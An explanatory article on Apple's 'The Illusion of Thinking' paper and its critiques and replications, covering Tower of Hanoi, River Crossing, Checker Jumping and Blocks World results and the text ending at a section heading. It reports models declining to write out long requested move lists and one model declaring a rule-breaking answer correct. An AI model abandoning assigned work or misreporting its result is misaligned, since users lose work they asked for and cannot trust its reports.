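# Expert critiques and replications of "The Illusion of Thinking" by Samy Bengio and colleagues at Apple

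## What the Apple paper tested and concluded

*The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, is a paper about the limits of AI "reasoning models", language models that work through a problem in writing before they answer. The researchers gave several of these models larger and larger versions of four logic puzzles. The models solved each puzzle up to some size and then failed completely, and the researchers suggested that current reasoning models may face a fundamental barrier to general reasoning. Other researchers and commentators re-ran the puzzles, disputed what the failures mean, or defended the result. Their argument mixes three separate questions: why the models failed, what makes one puzzle harder than another, and whether carrying out a long, known procedure tests reasoning at all.

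Parshin Shojaee and Iman Mirzadeh contributed equally as lead authors. Their co-authors were Keivan Alizadeh, Maxwell Horton, Samy Bengio and Mehrdad Farajtabar. Apple put the paper on its machine-learning website in early June 2025. In November the group revised it, adding an appendix answering their critics and cutting the largest versions of two of the puzzles. They presented it in December at NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences.

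### Reasoning models and why Apple used puzzles

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. An ordinary model starts its answer immediately. Developers train a large reasoning model ("reasoning model" for short) to first write a reasoning trace, a long chain of intermediate steps in which it can try an approach, check it and abandon it. OpenAI released an early example, o1-preview, in September 2024. Reasoning models tend to do better than ordinary ones on mathematics, logic and programming, but the extra text takes computing time. The token budget is the largest number of tokens a model may write in one answer, including its reasoning. The Apple team set it at 64,000 for the models whose traces they studied.

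The team criticized the usual mathematics and coding tests on two grounds. Test questions end up in training data, so a good score may come from memory, and a final answer reveals little about the steps that led to it. With puzzles, an experimenter can raise the difficulty by increasing the size while keeping the rules the same, and a simple program can check every step. Models may still solve puzzles from memory, though. Shin (2025), in a journal-club review also titled *The Illusion of Thinking*, noted that the Apple researchers never explicitly addressed whether models had seen these puzzles in training. In their revision, the Apple researchers accept that standard solutions to all four puzzles are probably in the training data.

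### The four puzzles

Tower of Hanoi has three pegs and N disks of different sizes, which start on the first peg with the largest at the bottom. The solver has to rebuild the stack on the third peg. Each move shifts a single disk, which must be the uppermost on its peg and cannot land on a smaller disk.

Three disks, numbered from smallest to largest, start on the first peg. Disk 1 moves to the third peg, disk 2 to the middle peg, and disk 1 onto disk 2. Disk 3 then moves to the empty third peg. Disk 1 returns to the first peg, disk 2 moves onto disk 3, and disk 1 moves onto disk 2. The solution takes seven moves, with three to clear the small disks away, one to move the large disk, and three to put the small ones back on top of it.

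The same plan works for any number of disks. To move N disks, the solver moves the N − 1 smaller ones to the middle peg, moves the largest, and then moves the smaller ones on top of it. If T(N) is the number of moves, then T(N) = 2T(N − 1) + 1 and T(1) = 1, which gives T(N) = 2^N − 1. No shorter solution exists. Each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves, so 8 disks take 255 moves, 10 take 1,023 and 15 take 32,767.

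In Checker Jumping, N red checkers start at the left of a row and N blue ones at the right, with one empty square between them. The goal is to swap the two colours. A checker can only move forward, either by sliding into the empty square next to it or by jumping over exactly one checker of the other colour. The shortest solution takes (N + 1)^2 − 1 moves, which is 3 when N is 1 and 24 when N is 4.

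River Crossing is a version of the missionaries and cannibals puzzle. N actors and their N agents must cross a river in a boat that cannot travel empty. No actor may be with another actor's agent, on either bank or in the boat, unless the actor's own agent is also there. The boat holds two people for up to three pairs and three people for larger groups. Three pairs need 11 crossings. Critics soon pointed out that these boat sizes make the puzzle impossible with six or more pairs.

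Blocks World starts with N lettered blocks in two stacks and room for a third. The solver may move only the top block of a stack, and must build one stack in which blocks from the two original stacks alternate. For example, if A starts under B and C starts under D, the final stack must be D, B, C, A from bottom to top. The shortest solution grows roughly in proportion to N.

### Models and scoring

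The team compared each reasoning model with an ordinary one from the same developer. It ran Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning on and off, and paired R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, with V3, DeepSeek's ordinary model. The team chose these models because it could read their reasoning traces. It used OpenAI's o3-mini only in experiments that required scores but not traces.

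Each model answered 25 times at each puzzle size. A program extracted the list of moves from each answer and ran it through a simulator. An answer counted as correct only if every move was legal and the last one reached the goal, though it did not have to be the shortest solution. Under this strict standard, an answer with one illegal move among 255 gets the same score as a blank one. The simulator also recorded the position of the first illegal move, so the later dispute about what caused the failures has more evidence to draw on than the scores alone.

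Reasoning models write far more than ordinary ones, so the team also compared the two using equal amounts of compute. In Shin's example, a reasoning model uses 10,000 tokens per attempt and an ordinary one uses 1,000. A fair comparison gives the ordinary model ten attempts and counts it as successful if at least one is right.

### What the researchers found

The results fell into three regimes of difficulty. Ordinary models did better than reasoning models on small puzzles, while reasoning models did better on medium ones. On large puzzles, the accuracy of both fell to about zero, which the paper calls accuracy collapse. Shin objects that the borders between the regimes seem to come from the models' own scores rather than an independent measure of puzzle difficulty. The objection is fair, because regimes drawn from the scores can describe how accuracy changes but can't explain why.

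The size at which collapse set in varied with the model and, much more, with the puzzle:

| Puzzle | What N counts | Shortest solution | Reasoning models collapse at roughly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | disks | 2^N − 1 moves | 8 disks (255 moves) |
| Checker Jumping | checkers per colour | (N + 1)^2 − 1 moves | 4 per colour (24 moves) |
| River Crossing | actor-agent pairs | grows about linearly | 3 pairs (11 moves) |
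| Blocks World | blocks | grows about linearly | 30 blocks |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning on, solved the five-disk Tower of Hanoi almost every time, which takes 31 correct moves in a row. It could not solve River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11 moves, and tended to break a rule around the fourth move. The Apple team guesses that large River Crossing problems are rare on the web, so the models had seen few of them. They warn against using computational measures alone to rank how hard the puzzles are for a model, and say they vary puzzle size mainly to track how a model performs within a single puzzle.

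"The Illusion of Thinking" calls one of its findings about reasoning effort, measured in tokens, counterintuitive. Effort rose with puzzle size, as expected, until the puzzle was nearly large enough to defeat the model. It then fell, even though most of the models were still well under their token budget. The drop was sharpest in o3-mini and milder in Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

The team also examined the partial solutions in Claude's traces. On easy puzzles, the model often found the right answer early and then kept exploring wrong ones. In one trace reprinted in the paper, it solves the two-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes three moves, and then works through the same solution six more times. On puzzles of medium difficulty, it tried wrong solutions first and found the right one late. On puzzles past the point of collapse, the traces contained no correct solutions.

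Two further results strongly influenced the paper's conclusion. When the team included a complete procedure for solving the Tower of Hanoi in the prompt, so that the model only had to follow it, accuracy did not improve and still collapsed at about the same puzzle size. They report the same result for Checker Jumping in the revised version. The first error also did not always come later as the puzzle grew. Claude sometimes made more than 100 correct moves with 10 disks but failed before the 50th move with 12. A solver that applied one method consistently should not fail earlier just because there are more disks.

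### From collapse to "fundamental barriers"

The sentence that caused most of the trouble comes in the paper's conclusion. Lawrence Chan (2025), in *Beware General Claims about Generalizable Reasoning*, a long critical essay, quotes it near the top: current approaches "may be encountering fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning". The paper never sets out the route to that sentence as a formal argument, but it runs roughly like this:

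1. On every puzzle, each reasoning model's accuracy falls to about zero beyond some size.
2. The models had room to do better, because they failed well short of their token budget and wrote less reasoning as the puzzles grew.
3. They did not simply lack a method, because supplying the algorithm did not help.
4. Solving these puzzles takes reasoning: grasping the rules, planning ahead, applying each step consistently. A model that fails at large sizes is therefore failing to reason.
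5. What stops these models on four puzzles would also stop models of the same kind on other problems.
6. Current approaches may therefore be meeting fundamental barriers to general reasoning.

The researchers support the first three steps with measurements. They largely assume the fourth when they describe what the puzzles require. The fifth is hard to reconcile with their own section on limitations, where they call the puzzles "a narrow slice of reasoning tasks" that may not represent the variety of real problems. Critics mostly accept that the models scored zero, but they dispute different parts of the inference from those scores to the paper's conclusion.

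Chan, who reproduced some of the results before writing about them, says people have been making this type of argument for sixty years. Researchers build a toy problem, enlarge it until a neural network fails, and infer a limit in principle. He thinks the Apple team overclaims, though no more than is typical of submissions to machine-learning conferences. The resemblance to older arguments doesn't make this one wrong, but it does mean that the step from "fails at this size" to "cannot reason" needs its own support.

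### The title and the headlines

The title lacks the "may" that hedges the paper's conclusion. It also fits the results badly, because an illusion of thinking should not help, and reasoning did help on puzzles of medium difficulty. The abstract on Apple's website ends by "raising crucial questions about their true reasoning capabilities". The November revision omits the words "crucial" and "true".

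Newspapers and websites went further. The subheading of The Guardian's *Advanced AI suffers 'complete accuracy collapse' in face of complex problems* (2025) called the paper "pretty devastating" and tied it to doubts about the race to match human intelligence. Live Science's *AI reasoning models aren't as smart as they were cracked up to be* described a major blow to Apple's competitors. MacRumors' *Apple Research Questions AI Reasoning Models Just Days Before WWDC* (2025) took the paper to show that these models rely on "sophisticated pattern matching rather than genuine reasoning". The paper's conclusion contains no such finding. The closest claim is the guess about River Crossing and the web, which the experiments did not test. In *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus took the results to cast serious doubt on whether language models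 on their own could ever reach artificial general intelligence, a subject the paper's conclusion does not raise. Within a week of publication, 9to5Mac's *New paper pushes back on Apple's LLM 'reasoning collapse' study* (2025) described the paper as widely cited proof that language models lack scalable reasoning.

Some of what the press reported came from the paper itself. The Apple team wrote about models failing to develop generalizable reasoning beyond certain thresholds, and about a fundamental limit on how the models' thinking scales. But the headlines left out that the evidence came from four puzzles and that the team only suggested its strongest claim.

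By mid-June, the paper had drawn several rebuttals, according to Tech Brew's *Apple caused an industry stir with paper challenging reasoning models* (2025). The most popular was Alex Lawsen's *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a short comment drafted largely by Anthropic's model Claude Opus. It attributed the failures to token limits and to River Crossing puzzles that have no solution. In a passage quoted in Kellogg's *Claude's rebuttal to Apple's recent paper went viral* (2025), Lawsen later explained that he had intended the comment as "obvious satire", although the complaint about unsolvable puzzles was serious.

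## Why models stop solving the Tower of Hanoi

Critics have proposed three explanations for why accuracy on the Tower of Hanoi falls to zero. The full list of moves may not fit in the token budget, the model may decline to work through so many moves, or it may attempt them all and make a mistake. All three can be true, because each fits a different range of puzzle sizes. Token limits matter from about 12 disks, and models seem to start declining to work through every move at around 8 or 9. Mistakes best explain the failures at the sizes where the collapse begins.

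### Running out of tokens

Lisan al Gaib, a pseudonymous commentator, re-ran the puzzle with Apple's exact prompts, and Zvi Mowshowitz reprinted the results in *Give Me a Reason(ing Model)*. Each move took about ten tokens to write, so a solution needs about 2,550 tokens for 8 disks, 10,230 for 10 disks, and 81,900 for 13 disks, which is more than the 64,000 that Apple allowed. Apple's prompt also told models to write out the complete list of moves whenever they explored a solution in their reasoning. A model that did this once and then repeated the list in its answer would run out of tokens at 12 disks. The original paper tested up to 20 disks, but a score of zero on a puzzle whose solution exceeds the token limit provides no evidence about a model's reasoning.

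In their November revision, the Apple researchers dropped every puzzle with more than 12 disks. They reply that the collapse begins at 7 or 8 disks, well within the token budget, and that the first error comes long before the end of the move list. With 8 disks, the error comes at around move 40 of 255 (elsewhere in the same appendix, they put it at around move 50). With 10 disks, it usually comes within about the first 100 of 1,023 moves. A model that had only run out of tokens would write correct moves until it had to stop.

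Su, Marques and colleagues (2025) independently found that accuracy collapsed even when models had tokens left, which supports Bengio and colleagues. In *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks for Deterministic Games*, they asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's models for complete solutions with up to 8 disks and a budget of 30,000 tokens. No answer reached the limit.

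### Declining to write out the moves

Chan found a different problem when he reproduced part of the experiment. With 9 or more disks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote that the task needed too many tokens to do by hand, gave the correct algorithm, and then produced a wrong list of moves without reasoning about them. When Chan used Claude Opus 4, a newer model, through the chat app, it regularly refused to attempt the list.

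The software engineer Sean Goedecke (2025), in *The illusion of "The Illusion of Thinking"*, saw something similar in DeepSeek-R1. Early in its reasoning trace for 10 disks, R1 worked out that the solution takes 1,023 moves and wrote that "generating all those moves manually is impossible". It then looked for a shortcut and failed to find one. On smaller puzzles, R1 wrote a paragraph or two about how tedious the task would be, then worked through the moves anyway. Goedecke argues that past 8 or 9 disks, the puzzle no longer tests whether a model can follow the sequence, but whether it can invent a way to avoid following it. He had seen traces only from R1 and offered to withdraw the point if other models behaved differently, but Chan's results suggest that Claude behaves in much the same way.

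Models declining to list every move would also explain why their reasoning effort drops on large puzzles. A model's trace grows with the solution while it works through every move, then shrinks once it switches to a short description of the algorithm, however much of its token budget is left. In Lisan al Gaib's runs, token use peaked at around 9 to 11 disks, the same range in which the models began objecting to the length of the list. Chan suspects that training is the cause. Developers reward models for solving mathematics problems and writing working code, and a model that writes out hundreds of steps of an algorithm would do badly at both.

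Colin Fraser, a critic whom Mowshowitz quotes, argues more simply that the models had the instructions and did not do the steps, so they can't do them. Mowshowitz replies that not doing something in one test does not show an inability to do it. The scores from 9 disks upward cannot show which of them is right, because a model that does not try scores zero whether or not it could solve the puzzle.

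Part of Apple's reply is also weaker if the model has stopped working through the puzzle. A list of moves written without reasoning is likely to go wrong early, so a first error within 100 moves at 10 disks would be no surprise. Apple's argument then depends on the cases at 7 and 8 disks. Even these are uncertain for Claude, because Lisan al Gaib reports that it stopped reasoning through the moves above about 7 disks, which is fewer disks than Chan observed. The evidence from R1 is clearer, because it solved 18.2% of its 8-disk puzzles, and so at least sometimes wrote out all 255 moves correctly, but solved none with 9 disks.

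### How mistakes add up

Suppose a model gets each move right with probability p, independently of the others. It then writes n correct moves in a row with probability p^n. Even a very reliable model soon fails at this:

| Disks | Moves | Perfect list at 99% accuracy per move | Perfect list at 99.9% accuracy per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
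| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | about zero | 1.7% |

Each extra disk doubles the number of moves and so roughly squares the chance of success. A gradual decline therefore looks like a cliff on a graph that plots success against the number of disks. R1 solved 18.2% of 8-disk puzzles, which corresponds to about 99.3% accuracy per move. At that rate, it would solve about 3% of 9-disk puzzles and would fail all 25 attempts in a batch more than 40% of the time. A constant error rate per move is therefore enough to explain R1's fall to zero at 9 disks.

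However, a constant error rate does not fit all the data. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved nearly all the 5-disk puzzles but almost none with 8 disks. If "nearly all" means 24 out of 25, it got about 99.9% of moves right, and at that rate it would have solved around 70% of the 8-disk puzzles.

The positions of the first errors also don't fit a constant error rate per move. If every move carried the same risk, the first error should come at a similar point whatever the size of the puzzle. At 99% accuracy, this would be around move 100 on average. Yet Claude sometimes failed much earlier with 12 disks than with 10. Individual runs would vary a lot by chance, so one such pair would mean little, but the Apple researchers report similar inconsistencies in other models. Claude could be using a method inconsistently, or it could be abandoning its step-by-step work more often at 12 disks than at 10. The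 researchers also observed that, past the point of collapse, ordinary models sometimes got further into the solution than reasoning models did, which is easier to explain if the reasoning models had stopped reasoning about the moves.

The Apple team tested one version of the error explanation, that random sampling causes the errors. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software normally draws one at random according to those probabilities. Over thousands of tokens, it will occasionally draw a bad one. A setting called temperature controls this randomness, and at zero the software always takes the most probable token. The team ran R1 at temperature zero, and it collapsed at 8 disks, one disk earlier than with random sampling. They conclude that sampling is not the main cause.

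This is good evidence that unlucky sampling is not the cause, but it does not rule out accumulating mistakes. In some positions the most probable token is wrong, and at temperature zero the model will choose it every time. R1 may have done slightly better with random sampling because that gave it a chance of avoiding such errors. Repeated attempts at temperature zero should be nearly identical, so 25 of them provide little more information than one.

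Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, give a more detailed account of how such mistakes build up. They always used 10 disks and varied only how many moves they asked for from the start of the solution. They labelled the disks in random order so that a memorized list would not help, and gave the models a rule that uses each move's number in binary to determine which disk to move. They tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and R1, typically 200 times at each length. Accuracy collapsed as they asked for more moves, even though the puzzle stayed the same size and the models already had the method.

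Their explanation concerns attention, which sets how much weight a model gives each earlier token. Small errors in those weights add up over a long text, and the model writes a wrong token when the total error crosses a threshold. Because the text repeats a few similar tokens, the errors tend to go in the same direction instead of canceling out. The resulting formula has two adjustable numbers, the noise rate r and the number q of directions an error can plausibly take. When q is 2, accuracy on a task of length c is 1 − e^(−1/(rc²)).

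The curve from Raju and Netrapalli's formula stays flat for longer than one based on independent errors, then drops more steeply. If both curves predict 63% accuracy at a given length, then at half that length independent errors give 79% and the formula gives 98%. At twice the length, the figures are 40% and 22%. The formula therefore predicts near-perfect scores on small puzzles followed by a sudden collapse.

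Raju and Netrapalli's formula fitted accuracy well on most of the eight tasks they tried, including the Tower of Hanoi. Other mechanisms could produce a similar curve, however, so the fit does not prove that their proposed mechanism is correct. The formula failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition. They suspected that the model was using different methods for numbers of different lengths, and the formula worked once they made the model follow a single method. Chan and Goedecke saw a comparable change of method in the Tower of Hanoi, so a single error curve is unlikely to describe all puzzle sizes.

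### Asking for a few moves at a time

*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, July 2025) tested whether shorter answers would help, using stepwise prompting. The researchers asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for a fixed number of moves, then started a new request from the position it had reached. They ran ten trials for each puzzle size from 3 to 10 disks. The model still failed consistently from about 8 disks, and the researchers conclude that limits on output length cannot be the whole explanation.

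They also had two models take turns, each proposing the next few moves after seeing the other's. This did worse, with trouble starting at 4 disks. In most trials the pair made no illegal moves but went back and forth between the same positions without reaching the goal.

The stepwise result is strong evidence that the token budget didn't cause the failures at 8 disks, but much weaker evidence about planning. One mistake in any request still ended the run, and an 8-disk solution still took at least 255 correct moves, so even a small error rate per move could make failure likely. Ten trials per size is also a small sample, since ten failures out of ten are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 25%. The researchers warn against reading too much into the fall in total token use on large puzzles, because a run that ends early uses few tokens regardless of how many the model spends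 on each request. But tokens per request also fell, which they interpret as the model implicitly recognizing that the task was beyond it.

In October 2025, Su and colleagues published an experiment that removed the rule that one mistake ends the run. A model moved one disk at a time by calling a program, which blocked illegal moves and returned the new position. The model could see its full history, and it could recover from a bad move because the goal in the Tower of Hanoi can be reached from any legal position. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.1 still collapsed at smaller sizes than when they wrote the whole solution at once. They got stuck in loops, and when they returned to a position, they often repeated what they had done there before.

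The models in the interactive test failed because they chose the wrong legal moves, not because they made illegal ones or lost track of the disks. Su and colleagues suggest that a model writing a full solution can rely on one it memorized in training, which helps less when it has to choose each move separately. The test result is the best evidence here that the failures involve more than careless execution. But the models had their reasoning turned off, and the team ran each size only once, so the result may not carry over to the reasoning models at the centre of Apple's paper.

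### A million moves without an error

In November 2025, a team mostly from the technology company Cognizant got a language model to solve the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model without extended reasoning. They made a separate request for every move, and the prompt contained the rules, the current position, the previous move and a simple procedure:

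- If the previous move did not move the smallest disk, move the smallest disk one peg clockwise.
- If it did, make the only legal move that does not involve the smallest disk.

The model answered with the next move and the resulting position, which the program passed on to the next request. For each move, the program collected answers until one had appeared three more times than any other. It threw out answers longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, because the team had found these were more often wrong.

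Voting greatly reduces errors. If each answer is correct with probability p and competes with a single wrong alternative, the first answer to lead by k votes is correct with probability 1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k). At 99.9% accuracy, a model working without votes would make about a thousand mistakes over the puzzle's million moves. Requiring a three-vote lead cuts the risk of a mistake to about one in a billion per move, or 0.1% for the whole puzzle.

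The calculation assumes that errors are independent, but they were not entirely so. One move needed 18 votes. For that move, the list for one peg began with disk 14 at the bottom and ended with disk 2 at the top, and sample wrong answers treated disk 14 as the top disk and moved disk 13 onto it. Setting the temperature to zero would not remove this kind of systematic error.

The team also measured the error rate for single moves and found that it barely changed as they added disks. A larger puzzle does not in itself make the next move harder for a model that already has the procedure and sees only the current position. The experiment does not require the model to find that procedure, remember earlier moves or decide how to divide up the work. Meyerson and colleagues say they designed the prompt to test execution separately from insight.

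Apple's researchers also gave models an algorithm, but it was harder to follow because it was recursive. A model had to keep track of unfinished steps nested inside one another, whereas Meyerson and colleagues' rule needs only the current position and the last move. The form of the algorithm can't fully explain the difference in results, though, because Raju and Netrapalli also supplied a move-by-move rule and accuracy still collapsed when models wrote the whole list of moves in one response. Splitting up the task and correcting errors along the way seem to have mattered more.

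### Newer models

In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026), who are affiliated with Apple and the Swiss university EPFL, compared these approaches on more recent models. They used o4-mini, GPT-5.2, and reasoning versions of Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V3.1. They put the best strategy in every prompt and asked for the solution in one answer, in stretches as long as the model chose, or one move per request. One move per request generally worked best on the Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping, although GPT-5.2 did better with longer stretches on larger puzzles.

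With up to 12 disks, o4-mini's error rate was at most 8% on any move, low enough for voting to correct. Most of its errors came from choosing the wrong move, and it rarely misreported the resulting position. Voting was less useful in Checker Jumping, where o4-mini and GPT-5.2 each got a few particular steps wrong more than half the time, so extra votes on those steps made the wrong answer more likely to win.

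GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, is the newest model in any of these experiments. "The Illusion of Thinking" reports the puzzle sizes at which models from early 2025 collapsed, and none of these re-runs shows where a model released in 2026 would fail.

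## The River Crossing puzzle and what makes a puzzle hard

The models Apple tested failed much sooner on River Crossing than on the Tower of Hanoi, at a River Crossing puzzle that can be solved in 11 moves. Neither token limits nor a gradual build-up of mistakes easily explains such an early failure. Critics mostly objected to the larger River Crossing puzzles, because some of those puzzles seemed to have no solution.

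### How many pairs a boat can carry

A two-person boat can get at most three pairs across the river, a three-person boat at most five, and a four-person boat any number. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues state these limits in their replication, citing earlier mathematical work on the puzzle.

The limit follows from the rule that no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. If there are agents on both banks, every actor must be on the same bank as their own agent, so people have to cross in whole pairs. A boat for three has room for only one whole pair. When one pair crosses and another brings the boat back, the number of people on each bank stays the same.

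The group can only make progress with crossings that start or end with all the agents on one bank. Early on, three agents can cross together to join their three actors, who have gone ahead. One pair then has to bring the boat back, which leaves two pairs on the far side. All the remaining agents must now cross together, and the boat holds three, so the puzzle can be solved with at most five pairs. If the boat holds four, two pairs can cross and one can return, so there is no limit on the number of pairs.

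In the main text of their first version, the Apple researchers described using a boat for three in all puzzles with more than three pairs, and they tested puzzles with well over five pairs. If that description was accurate, they marked models wrong for failing to solve impossible puzzles. Chan made this complaint in his essay but partly withdrew it in the comments after a reader pointed to the appendix. There, the researchers wrote that the boat typically holds three for "larger puzzles (N ≤ 5)", which suggests that they knew about the limit and used a bigger boat beyond it. Chan agreed that this was the more natural reading and that it would make the paper a bit better than he had portrayed it. He also thought that whoever wrote the appendix might have known about the limit while whoever ran the experiments did not.

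In their November revision, the Apple researchers dropped all puzzles with six or more pairs. They stressed that the models mostly fail on the remaining puzzles with three or more pairs, all of which can be solved. That part of the original finding still holds. If the boat held three, the scores for six or more pairs don't measure the models' ability, because those puzzles have no solution. If it held four, the scores would count against the models, because those puzzles are easy.

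The Apple researchers reprint a reasoning trace in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet makes basic mistakes on the two-pair puzzle, even though the prompt included a complete five-move solution to it as an example of the answer format. Claude rejected legal moves because it overlooked that an actor's own agent was on the same bank. It then settled on an answer that breaks the rule by leaving one actor with the other actor's agent, and declared it correct. A single trace can't show how often this happened, but here Claude had trouble checking the rule on a puzzle that needs hardly any planning.

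### Why a hundred pairs can be easier than five

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro only solvable puzzles, with 2 to 100 pairs, and ran each puzzle ten times. They used Apple's prompts with minor changes. Gemini reliably solved the puzzle with 100 pairs and a boat for four. It did worst with five pairs and a boat for three, and also struggled with four pairs and a boat for three. It used the most tokens on these two puzzles.

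With a two-person boat, Gemini had little trouble at any solvable size, including the three-pair puzzle that Claude failed. Apple's surviving result therefore holds for the models Apple tested, but not necessarily for other reasoning models from the same period.

The 100-pair puzzle has a very simple solution. Two pairs cross and one pair brings the boat back, so each round trip moves one pair over. After 98 round trips, the last two pairs cross together, for a total of 2 × 98 + 1 = 197 crossings. Partners stay together throughout, so no move breaks the rule and the solver doesn't need to try alternatives.

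A long answer is therefore not enough to make a model fail. But Gemini's success with 100 pairs is weak evidence of planning ability, since a model only has to find one rule and repeat it with new names. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues exaggerate when they call these puzzles highly complex tasks that would challenge human solvers, because writing out 197 crossings would be more tedious than difficult for a person.

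Five pairs with a boat for three can be done in just 11 crossings:

1. In the first four crossings, actors go back and forth until three of them are on the far bank.
2. Their three agents join them.
3. One pair brings the boat back.
4. The three agents on the near bank cross together, leaving their actors behind.
5. In the last four crossings, actors use the boat to fetch the others.

The middle of this plan allows few other moves. A pair has to go back, even though this looks like a step in the wrong direction, because otherwise the last three agents have no boat.

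In their discussion, Dellibarda Varela and colleagues explain the difficulty of five pairs differently, placing it on a boundary between two easier regions. They say that puzzles with more than five pairs and a boat for three have a broader range of solutions, but by their own condition for solvability, those puzzles have none. The large puzzles that Gemini solved had a bigger boat, so its results do not show that difficulty rises and then falls as the number of pairs alone increases.

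The Decoder, a technology news site, repeated this account and took it as support for Apple, arguing that models struggle most with tasks of moderate difficulty. But Apple reported that within each of its puzzles, accuracy fell as size increased and did not recover.

### Size, length, search and familiarity

"Complexity" in the Apple paper means puzzle size, which is different from the length of the solution. Search is the work of trying out possible moves to discover which ones lead to the goal, and familiarity is how much of the puzzle and its solution a model has seen in training. These can vary separately:

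| Puzzle | Solution | Simple rule that avoids search? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi, 5 disks | 31 moves | Yes | Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always succeeds |
| River Crossing, 3 pairs, boat for two | 11 moves | No obvious one | Claude 3.7 Sonnet fails |
| River Crossing, 5 pairs, boat for three | 11 moves | No obvious one | Gemini 2.5 Pro's worst result |
| River Crossing, 100 pairs, boat for four | 197 moves | Yes | Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably succeeds |

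Chan argues that Claude's two results differ because the Tower of Hanoi only requires a model to carry out a fixed procedure, while River Crossing requires it to search through possible solutions.

In their revision, the Apple researchers reply that River Crossing may generally offer more choices per move, but that this matters little at such small sizes. They argue that the search space for an 11-move River Crossing solution is vastly smaller than that for a 255-move Tower of Hanoi solution. They put more weight on their guess that such River Crossing puzzles were rare in the training data.

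They are right about the size of the search space. Six people can be divided safely between the two banks in only 22 ways, whereas 8 disks can be arranged legally on three pegs in 3^8 = 6,561 ways. But a solver who knows the Tower of Hanoi procedure never has to search those arrangements. In River Crossing with three pairs, there are 21 possible boatloads for the first crossing. Nine of them are safe, and the solver has to work out which of these can lead to a solution. Chan's explanation therefore accounts for the difference between the two puzzles. Apple's reply still makes the failure on River Crossing look bad, because a methodical solver could search the whole of such a small space within the token budget.

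Chan disputes the claim about training data. He found many solutions online, including on Wikipedia, for three pairs and a two-person boat, listed under the puzzle's more common names. He also suggests that Claude's failure counts against memorization, because a model reproducing a stored answer would have got it right.

However, Chan noticed that models did much better on this puzzle when he called it "jealous husbands" or "missionaries and cannibals" instead of describing it with actors and agents. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4 sometimes gave the correct final answer even when their reasoning had not reached it, which suggests that they had memorized the answer. He presents this as the best argument for the Apple paper.

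It is a strong case if it holds up. The jealous husbands puzzle is the same as Apple's apart from the names, so neither its length nor the amount of search can explain the difference in results. A model that had learned a general method should not need the familiar title. But Chan gives no success rates, and a proper test would run both wordings many times. Gemini also solved the puzzle with Apple's wording, so at least one model did not need the familiar names.

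### Checker Jumping and Blocks World

Other researchers have tested Checker Jumping under different conditions from Apple's. Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, gave nine kinds of puzzle to six models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro. Checker Jumping produced the steepest decline. Several models broke down at the second difficulty level, and all six had broken down by the fifth or sixth, with GPT-5 Pro lasting longest.

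These results broadly agree with Apple's, but Utsho and colleagues report them by difficulty level, which makes them hard to compare with the collapse Apple reported at four checkers per colour. Their checking program could also pass an illegal solution, because it accepts a jump over any checker, while the rules allow jumps only over the other colour.

Their other results make it difficult to rank the puzzles by difficulty. GPT-5 Pro did best on Checker Jumping but failed the Tower of Hanoi at the fourth level, where Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 still succeeded. On River Crossing, GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro continued to perform well, while the other models often failed from the second level onward.

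Whether Checker Jumping requires search depends on what the solver knows. According to *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026), it does, unlike the Tower of Hanoi, which has a known recursive solution. But Pushkin and Abbé gave their models a strategy that needs no search. They listed the few patterns that lead to a dead end and told the models to make any legal move that avoids them.

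To test whether an algorithm would help with Checker Jumping, Apple's researchers supplied pseudocode that tries each possible move in turn and backs up when it gets stuck. A model following it would have to carry out the whole search itself. Its failure to benefit is therefore much less surprising than the same result for the Tower of Hanoi, where the algorithm leads straight to the solution.

With the search removed, the models in Pushkin and Abbé's experiments had trouble writing out the new position after a move. The board was a row of letters, and o4-mini often chose the right move but then dropped an R from a long run of Rs. GPT-5.2 tended to add an extra B. Pushkin and Abbé suggest numbering the checkers to prevent this, but they did not test the idea.

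They got much further by having the models predict eight moves at a time and combining overlapping predictions by vote. With this method, o4-mini solved 76% of puzzles with 13 checkers per colour, which take 195 moves, and GPT-5.2 solved 80% with 17 per colour, which take 323. The models Apple tested had collapsed at 24 moves. The comparison is loose, since those models had to find a solution themselves and write it out in one answer.

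A brief search found no re-run of Blocks World. One would be useful because Apple's own results change greatly with the sampling temperature. With random sampling, DeepSeek-R1 solved 44.1% of the four-block puzzles and did not fall to zero until 30 blocks. At temperature zero, it fell to zero at four blocks. The Apple researchers say that sampling delays collapse "slightly" in the Tower of Hanoi and Blocks World. That fits the Tower of Hanoi, where the delay was one disk, but not Blocks World, where it was 26 blocks.

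## Whether carrying out a long procedure tests reasoning

Even if reasoning models cannot write out hundreds of puzzle moves without a mistake, Apple's conclusion about general reasoning follows only if writing out the moves requires reasoning. Critics and defenders of the paper disagree more about whether it does than about the models' scores.

### Whether the puzzles are a good test

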